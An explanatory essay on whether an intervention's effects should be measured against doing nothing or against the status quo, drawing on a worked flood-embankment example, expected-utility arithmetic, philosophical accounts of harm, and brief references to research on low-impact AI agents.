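# Setting the zero point: should an intervention be judged against doing nothing or against the status quo?

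## What a zero point is, and how doing nothing differs from the status quo

A baseline, or zero point, is the state of affairs with which someone compares the result of an action to judge whether the action was good or bad. Most people leave the baseline unstated, and for most everyday acts the choice makes no difference. But two natural baselines can lead to opposite judgments of the same act. One is the status quo, which is how things stood before the action, and the other is doing nothing, which is how things would have gone had the agent not acted. Philosophers argue over the choice when they define harm, and engineers face it when they design an artificial agent that should leave its surroundings alone. Governments need a rule for it before they can count the benefits of a sea wall. The choice has recently come up in arguments about AI companies, whose safety staff may make a technology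 less dangerous than it would have been without them while it still grows more dangerous every year.

### A worked example

An embankment protects a town from a river. The chance of a flood is 2% this year, but the embankment is wearing out. Next year the chance will be 10% if the repair crew does nothing, 5% if it patches the embankment and 1% if it rebuilds it. Patching would make the town safer than it would be if the crew did nothing, but less safe than it is this year.

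The patch lowers next year's risk by 5 percentage points compared with doing nothing, but raises it by 3 compared with this year's level. It leaves the risk 4 points higher than the crew's best option would have. If the crew patches the bank every year, the patch makes no change compared with a forecast that assumes this routine will continue. The table gives the change in next year's risk, in percentage points, for each option against each of these zero points.

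| What the crew does | Next year's risk | Against doing nothing (10%) | Against the status quo (2%) | Against the best option (1%) | Against business as usual (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 0 | +8 | +9 | +5 |
| Patches | 5% | −5 | +3 | +4 | 0 |
| Rebuilds | 1% | −9 | −1 | 0 | −4 |

Everyone here can agree on every fact about the river and still disagree about whether the crew helped.

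The doing-nothing baseline is what would have happened had the agent not acted. Because it is a counterfactual, nobody can observe it directly. Planners of public works use it anyway. The US Army Corps of Engineers (2019), for example, compares conditions with a project to conditions without it as standard procedure. The status quo baseline is how things stood just before the action, held fixed. Researchers on artificial agents call these two the inaction baseline and the starting-state baseline. The business-as-usual baseline is what would happen if everyone, including the agent, carried on as now.

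The best option is an odd choice of zero point because nothing can count as an improvement on it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make this criticism of theoretical work on AI risk, much of which measures an agent's performance by its distance from the optimum. An agent can fall short of the optimum and still do good, so this distance cannot distinguish a disappointing result from a harmful one. They draw the line between beneficial and detrimental performance at the value the world would attain if nobody deployed the agent. Using the worst case as the zero point has the opposite problem, because anything short of deliberate sabotage would count as a benefit.

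### When the two baselines part

If nothing would change without the intervention, doing nothing and the status quo give the same baseline. With a sound embankment, for example, the figure would still be 2% next year if the crew did nothing, so any change the crew made would be the same size measured from either baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) notes that, for artificial agents, comparison with the starting state works well when the agent is the only source of change.

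The baselines part when things get worse or better by themselves. Call the movement that would occur without the agent the drift, which in the flood example is 8 points. The change against the status quo then equals the change against doing nothing plus the drift:

(5 − 2) = (5 − 10) + (10 − 2), or 3 = −5 + 8.

Since the drift is the same whatever the crew does, the two measurements always differ by 8 points. They differ in sign only when the result is between 2% and 10%, as it is for the patch. The rebuild's result falls outside that range and is an improvement by both measurements.

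Drift can also reduce risk. Suppose a new reservoir upstream would by itself cut the town's risk from 2% to 0.5%, but because of the crew's clumsy digging, the risk only falls to 1%. The town is safer than it was last year, but less safe than if the crew had done nothing.

Doing nothing also differs from the status quo wherever things are already changing. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Daniel Immerman describes a patient whose disease makes him feel steadily worse, and whose doctor gives him a treatment that slows the decline without stopping it. After the treatment he is worse off than before but better off than he would have been without it. The same choice of baseline arises in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), which proposes to judge AI systems by how much they change what their users can do. That change can be measured from the user's ability before first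 using the system, or from the user's unaided ability at the later date being assessed. The paper recommends the first baseline for evaluating lasting changes in skill and the second for evaluating help in the moment.

### What counts as doing nothing

Not doing a particular thing differs from doing nothing. In Immerman's example, someone bops him on the shoulder. If she had not done that, she would have pulled his hair. If she had done nothing to him, she would have pestered the person in the next seat. Likewise, a crew that had not patched the embankment might have rebuilt it, and compared with rebuilding, the patch adds 4 points of risk. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), which offers a formal measure of harm, warns against assuming that if an action "had not been performed", the agent would have done nothing. It compares this to medicine, where researchers may measure a drug's effect against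 no treatment or against another treatment. The definition of an effect does not specify which comparison to use.

Suppose, though, that everyone agrees to compare the patch with inaction. It remains open who is inactive, and how thoroughly.

On the plainest reading, doing nothing means that the agent is present but takes no action. Krakovna and colleagues give their artificial agent a "noop" action, which has the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step, and define inaction as choosing it every time. This is harmless for a cleaning robot but dangerous for a driver. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, observe that an AI system in control of a car on a highway will probably crash it by doing nothing. Starting the comparison from the moment the system took over from a human does not help, they add,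 because the car was already moving. Immerman raises a milder problem for people, which is that a person who sits quietly in a room still uses up some of the oxygen. "Nothing" might therefore have to mean "virtually nothing", or else neither harming nor benefiting anybody, and he leaves the choice open.

Doing nothing can also mean that the agent is absent. In early work on low-impact AI systems, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein imagined a system that nobody ever turns on. Lindner and colleagues note that this differs slightly from a system that sits idle, because an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings. The difference can be large. Suppose the town's residents, with no crew to rely on, would have mended the bank themselves and brought the risk down to 4%. Then the patch lowers the risk by 5 percentage points compared with an idle crew but raises it by 1 compared with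 no crew.

In ordinary speech, a crew that does the same work every year has also done nothing, in the sense of nothing new. This is business as usual, and the Environment Agency, which oversees flood defence in England, distinguishes it from doing nothing. Its *FCERM appraisal technical guidance* (2022), on flood and coastal erosion risk management, treats continuing existing maintenance as doing something. One of its examples is a proposal to run a pumping station without upkeep until the pumps fail. Running the pumps still takes effort and money, so the do-nothing baseline has to assume that the station stops.

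The Scottish Government's *Flood protection schemes* guidance defines "do nothing" differently depending on the site. It means leaving natural processes alone where no flood scheme exists, and immediately stopping all maintenance and repair where one does. If the law doesn't allow the authority to stop, the guidance instead uses the least the authority may legally do. A legal duty can therefore shift the zero point, and any project on that site will then look less beneficial than it would if compared with stopping all maintenance and repair.

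Finally, "doing nothing" may mean that nobody acts. The Environment Agency's baseline has no repairs, emergency responses or flood warnings, and the agency estimates the damage that would follow if no one did any further flood work. This baseline is harsher than one that removes only a particular crew, although the agency allows that an abandoned embankment may keep holding back water for some years. In Marklund and colleagues' baseline, by contrast, only the AI agent is missing, and the people around it may well keep improving things. Removing everyone else's efforts from the baseline can give the crew a good deal of extra credit for work that its neighbours would have done anyway.

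The meaning of "doing nothing" also depends on when the inaction starts. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of attempts to build AI systems that disturb the world very little, distinguishes a world in which the agent has never acted from one in which it stops acting from now on. If the crew's predecessors built the embankment, the town would have no embankment had no crew ever worked there, but it would have an ageing one if the crew stopped work today. Immerman takes "nothing" to cover the same period as the action being judged. The 10% in the flood example follows his convention, so it describes a crew that stays idle over the coming year and leaves earlier work standing.

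### What counts as the status quo

"The status quo" can mean the present state or the present course. The town's risk is now 2% and rising, and how far it will rise depends on whether the present course includes the crew's yearly patch. The risk is heading for 5% with the patch, which is the business-as-usual figure, and 10% without it, which is the figure for doing nothing. Two residents who both say they are judging the patch against "the way things are" may therefore be using baselines as much as 8 points apart. Strictly, the status quo baseline is the present state, 2%. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* separates the two ideas, using "contemporary state" for the world at the moment the agent becomes available and "baseline value" for what follows from that state if nobody deploys the agent.

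Using the present state as the zero point also requires deciding what to hold fixed. *Identify the type of project and set the project baseline*, a page of the Environment Agency's current guidance, assigns projects that continue an existing approach a "sustain standard of service" baseline, which is the cheapest work that keeps a defence performing as its management plan requires. This baseline differs from both doing nothing and holding risk at its current level. The technical guidance warns that the risk may keep changing under this baseline, because it leaves out such things as climate change. A bank kept at its present height will let in more floods as the river rises, so the crew would have to build it higher to hold the risk at 2%.

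### Why moving the zero leaves the ranking alone

Economists and decision theorists represent what a person wants with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. An option's expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. If a dry year has a utility of 100 and a flooded year has a utility of 0, doing nothing has an expected utility of 90, patching 95 and rebuilding 99.

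To put the zero at doing nothing, subtract 90 from each score. The options now stand at 0, 5 and 9. To put it at the status quo, subtract 98, the value of a year with a 2% risk, and they stand at −8, −3 and +1. The patch has gone from a plus to a minus. Its place in the order has not moved, and neither have the gaps: patching beats doing nothing by 5 under both zeros, and rebuilding beats patching by 4. The same holds for any constant c. If p is the chance of a flood, adding c to both outcomes gives

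p(0 + c) + (1 − p)(100 + c) = 100(1 − p) + c,

which is the old score plus c, whatever p may be. Every option rises or falls together.

This still holds when the options have costs. Suppose the patch costs the town the equivalent of 1 unit of utility and the rebuild 6. Doing nothing still scores 90, while patching now scores 94 and rebuilding 93, so the town should patch. Measured from the status quo, doing nothing scores −8, patching −4 and rebuilding −5. Patching is still the right choice, even though all three options count as making matters worse.

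The arithmetic rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. If a person's preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms, then some utility function represents that person as maximising expected utility. The function is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that multiplying all its values by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way, and neither zero marks an absence of heat. The philosopher Lara Buchak concludes in *Decision Theory* that the zero point of a utility function is not a "real" fact about the agent. *Choosing the Zero Point*, one of the forum essays that gave the question its name, starts from the same observation.

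Researchers use this freedom when they need a fixed reference point. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) describes an audit that asks language models for the highest price at which an item is worth buying. The analysis sets the utility of buying nothing to zero. At the highest price, buying and not buying are equally attractive, so the item's utility minus the price is also zero, and the price equals the utility. A different zero would also have worked, but it would have added a constant to the equations.

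The argument assumes a chooser who cares only about how the town ends up. The zero point would affect the preferences of a crew that cared about the size of its own contribution, or that minded causing a loss more than missing a gain.

If the ranking stays the same wherever the zero is set, it is not obvious what the plus or minus sign is for. The townspeople do not need it to choose between patching and rebuilding, but they may want it afterwards, when they decide whether to thank or blame the crew. A rule that forbids the crew to endanger the town cannot be applied to the patch until somebody specifies the baseline for measuring danger. Similarly, a householder who claims compensation for a flooded kitchen has to show that the crew left her worse off than some baseline. The sign may also affect whether the crew goes out in the rain. The legal scholar Eyal Zamir (2012) summarises Daniel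 Kahneman and Amos Tversky's psychological theory that people generally perceive outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point and feel the losses more sharply. He adds that the reference point is usually, but not always, the status quo.

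## The case for doing nothing as the zero

Philosophers have argued about baselines mainly while trying to define harm. The definition they discuss most is the counterfactual comparative account, on which an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, says that an event harms a person overall if she is better off in the possible world without that event that is most similar to ours. Life-saving surgery harms a patient in one respect, because the surgeon cuts him open, but benefits him overall.

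The account works well when conditions are already changing. For example, it doesn't count a treatment as harmful if it only slows a patient's decline. But "otherwise" refers to whatever the agent would have done instead, which may be something other than doing nothing.

### Bobby Knight and the preemption problem

Alastair Norcross devised the best-known counterexample. Bobby Knight, a basketball coach with a famous temper, chokes a philosopher named Phil over a perceived slight. Knight has been taking anger-management classes, and if he had not applied what he learned there, he would have dismembered Phil. So if Knight had not choked Phil, Phil would have lost his limbs. Because the choking leaves Phil better off than he would otherwise have been, the counterfactual comparative account implies that it does not harm him and, if benefit mirrors harm, that it benefits him.

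Philosophers call cases like this, in which a bad event forestalls a worse one, preemption. In a less awkward case, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him, and Hanna thinks it plausible that the heart attack did him no overall harm. That is much harder to say about Phil. Ben Bradley, whom Hanna quotes, complained that people could make their cruelties beneficial "merely by becoming a rage-filled lunatic" with worse things in mind. He proposed that moral theory do without the notion of harm.

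In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman still defines harm by comparison but changes the baseline. He proposes that one person harms another when the second would have fared better had the first done nothing to them. He imagines Phil answering Knight's excuse with "I'd have been much better off if you'd just left me in peace." On this account, it no longer matters what Knight would have done in a worse temper.

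Suppose Phil's welfare is 0 if Knight leaves him alone, −20 if Knight chokes him and −100 if Knight dismembers him. The choking scores −20 − (−100) = +80 if it is compared with the dismemberment Knight would otherwise have carried out, but −20 if it is compared with doing nothing.

The standard comparison can also imply harm where there is none. Immerman imagines cheering up a sad friend with kind words when he would otherwise have offered to take her out for a meal, which would have pleased her more. If the words are worth 5 to her and the meal 8, the words score −3 against the alternative, which implies that he harmed her by comforting her. The words score +5 when compared with doing nothing.

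Hanna responds differently to the Knight case. He compares the act with the closest world in which the agent does not freely perform an act of the same type, with the type determined by the agent's most fundamental intention. Knight meant to hurt Phil, so the comparison is with a world in which Knight does not try to hurt him and presumably leaves him alone. Immerman replies with a version of the case in which a deluded Knight believes that beating people with a baseball bat makes them better. Had this Knight not meant to hurt Phil, he would have tried to help him by beating him with the bat, which would have done more damage than the choking. Hanna's test therefore counts the choking as harmless, while a comparison with inaction counts it as a harm regardless of Knight's beliefs.

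### Why inaction makes a good zero

Immerman also argues more generally that a baseline should hold outside factors constant, as medical researchers do when they compare treated patients with untreated ones instead of comparing patients before and after treatment. The disease runs its course in both groups, so it cannot explain the difference between them. Likewise, comparing the embankment crew's patch with inaction does not count the 8 points of wear against the crew, since the bank would have worn without them.

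In his view, tracing causes would not be enough. Suppose a passer-by pushes a pedestrian out of the path of a car, and she falls and skins her knee. The push caused an injury and left her worse off than she was a moment earlier. It also saved her life, but we can see that only by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the push.

The baseline should also be neutral, which dismemberment is not. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, points out that if the baseline is the agent's next most likely act, the more malevolent a person is, the more of his cruelties count as benefits, because he would otherwise have done something worse. A generous person's kindnesses tend to count as harms, because she would otherwise have done something kinder. If the baseline is inaction instead, both people's acts are compared with the same thing.

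"Neutral" might mean doing one's duty and no more. That definition would also handle Knight's case, since he had a duty not to attack Phil. Immerman rejects it because he thinks harm and duty can vary independently, and a baseline should allow for that. He gives the example of a parent who can protect a toddler from an attacking dog only by throwing a rock at it. The parent had a duty to throw the rock, so by this measure the injured dog was not harmed. He also cites ordinary speech, where a police officer who answers a complaint by saying that he did nothing to the man is denying harm, while one who says that he was following his duty is offering an excuse for it.

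Immerman concludes that only something very close to his own account meets all these requirements. But only the requirement to hold outside factors constant helps decide between doing nothing and the status quo. How things stood before an act doesn't depend on the agent's character or anyone's duties, so the status quo seems as neutral as inaction. The argument for inaction over the status quo therefore rests on drift, and on the idea that people should not be held responsible for trends they did not start.

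### Pressing 99 when 0 would do

Doing nothing can be a terrible option. In *Morality by Degrees* (2020), Norcross imagines a scientist with buttons numbered 0 to 99 that control a victim's pain. If nobody presses a button within thirty seconds, the victim will suffer agony. Button 99 reduces the agony slightly, 98 reduces it slightly more, and so on down to 0, which spares him all pain. The scientist was about to watch without pressing anything, but he hands control to a visitor who has stumbled in, and she presses 99.

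Compared with doing nothing, the agent has benefited the victim. Using her absence as the baseline gives the same answer, because the scientist would have let the agony continue. Norcross thinks this answer is clearly wrong, because the victim need not have suffered at all, and if any act harms, this one does. He uses the case to support his view that whether an act harms depends on the conversation in which people judge it.

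Eggleston defends the unwelcome verdict that the visitor benefits the victim by pressing 99. The victim's agony doesn't prove that she harmed him, since a doctor's painful treatment can benefit a patient who would have suffered more without it. She could have pressed 0, but that shows only that another act would have benefited him more. Perhaps pressing 99 is harmful if any of her options is, but none is, because every button leaves the victim better off than no button. Eggleston writes that only a monster would deliberately choose 99, and one can hold that against her while granting that she did the victim a very small good.

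Eggleston then reverses the case. Vincent is about to enjoy extreme pleasure, and every button in front of Angela would reduce it, 99 by a little and 0 to nothing. She presses 99. By reasoning parallel to Norcross's, she has not harmed Vincent, because he still has great pleasure and could have had none. But she took away some of the pleasure he was going to have, and Eggleston finds it natural to call that harm. In a further variant, he returns to the victim in pain and adds eleven buttons, of which 100 has the same effect as pressing nothing and 101 to 110 make the agony worse. Pressing 99 now looks much more like a benefit, although its effect is the same as before.

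The reversed case is Eggleston's best argument, because it suggests that when cruelty is not distracting them, people do measure from what was going to happen anyway. The original verdict is still uncomfortable, because the victim cannot tell the visitor, as Phil could tell Knight, that he would have been better off left alone. He can only complain that she withheld a benefit, since she could have spared him everything without losing anything herself. Anyone who keeps doing nothing as the zero must therefore accept that a person can behave monstrously towards a victim without harming him.

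### Batman's golf clubs and the seated lifeguard

Withheld benefits are also a problem for the counterfactual comparative account. In Bradley's example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off had Batman not changed his mind, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Many people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him. Philosophers call this the omission problem.

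The account does not count every missed benefit as a harm. In *Doing Harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) discuss Clark, who wonders whether to give Jimmy a $50 bill and decides against it. Had Clark not made that decision, he might have stayed undecided or forgotten about it, and Jimmy would be no richer. The decision therefore need not have harmed Jimmy. But this defence works only if Jimmy's *not receiving* $50 is not itself an event. If it is, it harms him, and even if he did get $50, he would be harmed by not getting $1,000.

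Defenders of the account have answered the golf clubs case in two ways. Justin Klocksiem accepts that Robin suffers a harm but denies that Batman harms him. Carlson and colleagues reply that anyone whose act is a harm to another person thereby harms that person. Hanna accepts that Batman harms Robin, but says the harm is small. He argues that the Joker harms Robin, and does so only through Batman's change of mind, so if the Joker's part is harmful, Batman's is too.

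Immerman argues more simply that Batman failed to benefit Robin but did not harm him, because Robin ends up exactly as he would have if Batman had done nothing to him. This answer still works if Batman gives the clubs to the Joker. In that version Batman does act and still seems not to harm Robin, so we cannot clear him by saying that he did not act.

One problem with measuring harm against doing nothing is that a lifeguard who stays in her chair while a swimmer drowns has not harmed him. She did nothing to him, so he cannot be worse off than if she had done nothing to him. The same reasoning applies to all neglect. Immerman accepts this result for an owner who adopts a dog and then ignores it, and says that neglect can be very wrong without being a harm. A man who walks past a drowning child because he doesn't care behaves far worse than a woman who accidentally steps on a stranger's foot,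 though only the woman has harmed anyone. Neglect tends to be especially bad because it often causes great suffering and because the neglectful person has often taken on a duty to help.

This position is consistent, and Immerman can still say that drowning a niece is worse than ignoring her while she drowns. But a measure of harm is not enough to explain what the lifeguard did wrong; we also need a separate account of her duties. The claim that inaction never does harm is also debatable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* cites an actor who spoils a performance by failing to turn up, although philosophers disagree about how to classify such cases. If we measured harm from what duty requires, the lifeguard's stillness would count as a harm, but the dog would again count as unharmed.

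### Someone already in motion

Doing nothing is easy to picture when a person is standing still, but harder when avoiding harm takes effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how *not* killing can take physical effort with the example of someone who must hold tight to a tree to stop his light vehicle, whose brakes have failed, from running into a pedestrian. If he lets go, he kills her. Yet letting go may also be the closest he can come to doing nothing, in which case holding on counts as a favour to her and letting go scores zero.

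Immerman compares an act with doing nothing only during the period of the act. This handles the case of a poisoner who changes his mind and knocks the glass out of his victim's hand, startling her and causing a minor injury. The knock benefits her because, had he done nothing at that moment, she would have drunk the poison. By the same reasoning, a driver who brakes late and hits a pedestrian at 20 miles an hour benefits her by braking, since the car would otherwise have hit her at 60. Over the whole journey, however, the driver left her worse off than if he had done nothing, because then he would not have driven there at all.

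The result of comparing an intervention with doing nothing depends on when the period being judged starts. Suppose a patient would live ten more years without an operation. A surgeon opens him up, makes a mistake and closes the wound, and the patient lives for five. If the surgeon had stopped with the wound open, the patient would have died within the hour. Measured from the first incision, the surgeon shortened the patient's life by five years, but measured from just before the stitching, the surgeon lengthened it by about five. Walking out just before the stitching would score zero when measured from that point, because it would count as doing nothing, even though the patient would die.

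Immerman finds some use in being able to choose the period over which harm is judged. Suppose Batman gives Robin the golf clubs and then takes them back. Immerman can explain why people feel torn about whether Batman has harmed Robin. The whole exchange leaves Robin as he was at the start, but the taking alone leaves him worse off. Still, someone has to choose the period before the account can be applied, and a negligent driver will prefer a short one.

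Courts face the same difficulty. One opinion in the American case *Behrendt v. Gulf Underwriters Insurance* cites the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a reference work on the law of civil wrongs. According to that opinion, a careless omission is negligence, just as a careless act is, if the person's entire course of conduct has created a risk of physical harm. We could apply this wider view to the doing-nothing zero by starting the inaction before the agent created the danger. The results for the driver and the surgeon would then be sensible, but this would require an extra rule that Immerman's definition does not contain.

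An example of Hanna's raises a different problem. A woman angers a man who starts turning into the Hulk, the comic-book giant. If he does nothing, he will lose control and smash her, so he locks her in a basement and roughs her up in the process. Hanna thinks he has benefited her, and that a Knight likewise benefits Phil by choking him when that is the only way the enraged Knight can stop himself from dismembering Phil. Whether the man has benefited the woman depends on what "doing nothing" means, which Immerman leaves open. If it means sitting idle while the change takes hold, he has. But Immerman's definition refers to doing nothing *to her*, and smashing her is doing something to her. On this stricter reading, she would have been left in peace, so locking her in the basement harmed her.

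### When someone else would have acted

The baseline of doing nothing includes whatever other people would have done if the person had not acted. This works well for rescue cases. Immerman points out that a passer-by who breaks both of a pedestrian's legs while pushing her clear of a car has still benefited her, because the car would have killed her. If the push sends her under a second car and she dies anyway, he has neither benefited nor harmed her.

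The reasoning is much less attractive when applied to murderers. Suppose two rival gangs each order a member to kill a politician called Paul. One of the men kills Paul, knowing that the other, Rivaille, would otherwise do it. Paul would have died anyway, so the killer has not left him worse off than doing nothing would have. Immerman admits that this may seem counterintuitive, but replies that the standard counterfactual account has the same implication, and that anyone who disagrees has to explain why the failed rescue was not a harm too.

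Those replies show that other views share the problem, but they don't solve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Frances Howard-Snyder's case of Franz, a Gestapo torturer who tortures someone to death while his colleague Hans is ready to take over. Franz clearly killed the victim, and Hans's readiness makes the act no less wrong. Comparing what happened with a world in which the agent never existed doesn't help either. Suppose a king refuses food to his spendthrift younger brother, who starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have had the throne and plenty to eat. By this test the king killed his brother, when in fact the king only let him die.

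Immerman's more constructive idea is to judge several people's acts as a set. In his example, two assassins work as a pair. One gives a witness a toxin that knocks him out, and the other stabs him to death. The toxin spared the witness from being awake for the stabbing, and the stabbing spared him from waking in agony and dying hours later. But he would have lived if both assassins had done nothing to him, so the two acts together harmed him. Immerman leaves open whether each act is harmful because it belongs to the set, and how to divide the harm between them.

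This works for the assassins because both of them acted. Rivaille did nothing to Paul, so the set of acts people performed has only one member, and the killing still counts as harmless. To count it as a harm, the baseline would also have to leave out what Rivaille would have done. But leaving out other people's possible acts this freely gives the wrong result in the rescue case, because without the oncoming driver the pedestrian was never in danger, and the passer-by broke her legs without saving her from anything. Immerman says much work remains on such cases.

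### Several acts at once

The most damaging objection to Immerman's account involves only one agent. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (2025), describe Alexander, who kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song. If he had not sung, he would still have kicked. If the kick is worth −10 to Brian and the song +6, Brian ends up at −4. Without the song he would have been at −10, so the song did him good. But Immerman's account implies that the singing harmed him, because he would have been at 0 if Alexander had done nothing to him. In a companion case, the kick is softer and the song nicer. If the kick is worth −6 and the song +10, the victim ends up at +4, and the account implies that the kick was harmless.

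Their earlier paper, *Against the Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm* (2023), relied on cases closer to preemption. In one, Batman asks Catwoman, a golf expert, what to buy for Robin. She recommends an excellent set of clubs, and would otherwise have recommended a cheaper set. If she had ignored the request, Batman would have bought an even better set out of ignorance, so compared with doing nothing, her good advice harmed Robin. Johansson and Risberg now grant that this verdict is defensible, because Catwoman diverted Batman when he was already on his way to buying the better present, a feature that the case of Alexander's song lacks.

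They also consider two ways to mend the account. The first compares the song with a world in which Alexander neither sings nor does anything *instead of* singing. That may fail if he is determined to do either two things to Brian at once or nothing at all, because in that world he doesn't kick Brian either. The second asks how Brian would have fared if Alexander had only sung. This works for the song but fails for a woman who injects someone with two chemicals that cause enormous pleasure together and enormous pain separately. Each injection would count as a harm, although the recipient feels only pleasure.

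A more modest version avoids these counterexamples by judging only a person's total effect on someone else, which it counts as harmful if the other is worse off than if the person had done nothing to them. Alexander's total effect on Brian is then −4, which seems right. Johansson and Risberg find this version disappointing because they want to know which particular acts harm. But the total is what matters to a town that asks whether its repair crew did good or harm over the year. If the town then wants to sort the crew's good jobs from its bad ones, it will have to compare each job with how the year would have gone without it, which brings back the counterfactual comparative account and its difficulty over Knight.

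## The case for the status quo as the zero

Measuring from doing nothing is hard mostly because we have to say what would have happened without the act. The temporal account avoids this by holding that an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they were before. For the embankment, this means measuring every option from this year's 2%.

Few philosophers accept the status quo as the zero point for harm. The legal scholar Yan Kai Zhou defends this view in *What it means to suffer harm*, while calling it the most unpopular account of suffering harm. Its defenders usually mean harm in some respect, not harm overall. Rabenberg's *Harm* (2015) sets out a version in which a person suffers harm when some component of her well-being drops. On this version, a drug that cures a paralysed left hand but paralyses the right little finger does some harm, even if the patient is very glad to have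 taken it.

### What people have and can lose

The main earlier argument for this view is in Perry's *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003), which starts from a Wisconsin lawsuit of the 1920s. Two fires, started separately, joined and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Perry changes the facts so that one fire burns the house and, by using up the fuel in between, stops the other, which would have reached the house at the same moment. The owner is then never worse off than he would have been without the first fire. Perry thinks it indisputable that the first fire harmed him, because he had a house and lost it. Whether the person who lit it must pay is a further question, and the answer may depend on how the second fire began. This is a case of preemption, like the Knight case, and comparing the owner's situation with his past gives the natural answer without asking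 what else threatened the house.

The account also separates losses from missed benefits. Robin never had the golf clubs that Batman decided to keep, so he lost nothing. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, points out that people who lose welfare can generally claim compensation, while people who merely fail to gain it generally cannot. This is easy to explain if only losses are harms. But Perry, who agrees that harm is a loss, thinks courts should often set the *amount* of compensation based on what the victim would have had without the wrong.

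People can also disagree about what somebody had. Perry discusses Joel Feinberg's case of a kidnapper who keeps a model from a beauty contest where she would have won first place and a million dollars. Feinberg thought she was no worse off than before. Perry replies that she had the option of entering and lost it. Unruh describes Ann, who stops Bob from buying a lottery ticket that would have won, and concludes that Bob has suffered no harm. Perry and Unruh both measure from the past, but they seem to disagree about Bob, because Perry's reasoning counts the option Bob lost as something he had.

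### An earlier state that people can inspect

This year's embankment could be inspected, but once the crew has patched it, nobody can observe how it would have held up without the patch. The 2% is also an estimate, but it describes something that existed. Immerman, who rejects the temporal account, grants that its biggest attraction may be that it needs no counterfactuals, which have caused problems in other parts of philosophy.

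If the status quo is the zero, what the agent or anyone else would otherwise have done also makes no difference. In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, Norcross (2025) shows how much this can matter on other baselines by adding a bystander to his case of the hundred buttons. The bystander leaves when he sees the visitor at the controls. If she had never come, the bystander would have pressed 0 and spared the victim all pain. So when she presses 99, she benefits the victim compared with sitting idle but harms him compared with being absent. Either way, the victim was not yet in agony before she acted, so her act left him far worse off, and Norcross wants to call it a harm.

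But the verdict would be the same if 99 were the only button that worked. The visitor would then have done all she could for the victim, and he would still be far worse off than a minute earlier.

### The doctor who slows a decline

In Norcross's own counterexample to the temporal account, as Eggleston retells it, a doctor treats a terminally ill patient who is getting worse. The case is much like Immerman's, except that the treatment itself causes some suffering. Suppose the patient's welfare is −10 before treatment and −25 afterwards, and would have been −40 without it. The doctor's act then scores −15 compared with the patient's welfare beforehand, but +15 compared with leaving the patient alone. Norcross uses the case to argue against the idea that an act is good if it leaves overall welfare higher than it was, and against the corresponding idea about harm. Eggleston disputes much else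 in Norcross's book but agrees with him here.

Unruh answers by distinguishing harm from harming. Harm is a condition a person is in, and harming is something one person does to another. The temporal account, as she defends it, concerns only harm. It implies that the patient suffers harm, which is true because she is getting worse, but not that the doctor harmed her.

This saves the account from the counterexample, but it seriously weakens the case for using the status quo as the zero for judging interventions. The townspeople already know that their risk went up. They want to know what the crew did about it, which is a question about harming. Unruh herself suggests that the counterfactual account appeals to people because of their intuitions about harming, and that the mistake is to present it as an account of harm.

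She gives a similar answer to a case in which a patient is about to recover and a doctor gives a drug that delays the recovery. The patient is as ill after the drug as before it, so the drug seems to do no harm. Unruh replies that the patient is worse off than before falling ill, and that the doctor made the harm more severe by making it last longer. The first part of this reply moves the starting point back to before the illness, so a before-and-after comparison has to specify which earlier time counts as "before". The second part relies on a counterfactual comparison, since the illness lasted longer than it would have without the drug.

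### People who were never better off

Unruh accepts one counterexample to the temporal account. Someone born with a painful condition has never been better off, so the account implies that this person suffers no harm, however bad the pain. The rival non-comparative account, on which people suffer harm when they are badly off, handles this case but fails when a professor takes a drug that lowers her very high IQ by a few points. It implies that she suffers no harm because she is still very intelligent, even though she has lost something.

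Unruh therefore combines the two. On her hybrid account a person suffers harm if and only if either

1. the person is in a state of ill-being, meaning below a neutral level of welfare, or
2. the person's well-being, meaning welfare above that level, is lower than it was before.

Unruh defines benefit symmetrically. A potion that eases Cinderella's toothache from −8 to −3 (illustrative figures) leaves her in both a harmed state, because the tooth still hurts, and a benefited state, because it hurts less. Unruh warns against adding the two results together. If Ann falls from 15 to 5, her loss (−10) and her current level (5) add up to −5. That would put her level with Bob, who has been at −5 all his life, which Unruh finds very implausible.

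The hybrid account thus has two zeros, a moving one set by each person's past and a fixed one set by the neutral level. A town whose flood risk has always been 10% shows why someone might want both. The town is no worse off than before, so its problem shows up only against a fixed standard of tolerable risk. But under a fixed standard alone, a crew that brought the risk down to 10% looks the same as one that let it rise to 10%.

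### Asking what caused the worsening

A different repair keeps the past as the baseline but adds a condition about who or what caused the change. *What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou 2024) proposes that to harm someone is to cause them to become worse off than they were before. The disease, not the treatment, caused the patient's decline, so on this view the doctor did not harm the patient. Zhou adopts no particular theory of causation and relies on common-sense judgments about causes. This assumes that simple counterfactual theories of causation are false, since otherwise the account would again depend on what would have happened. Perry allows that tracing causes may take some counterfactual inquiry, but holds that whether the thing caused was a *harm* depends only on how the person fared before and after.

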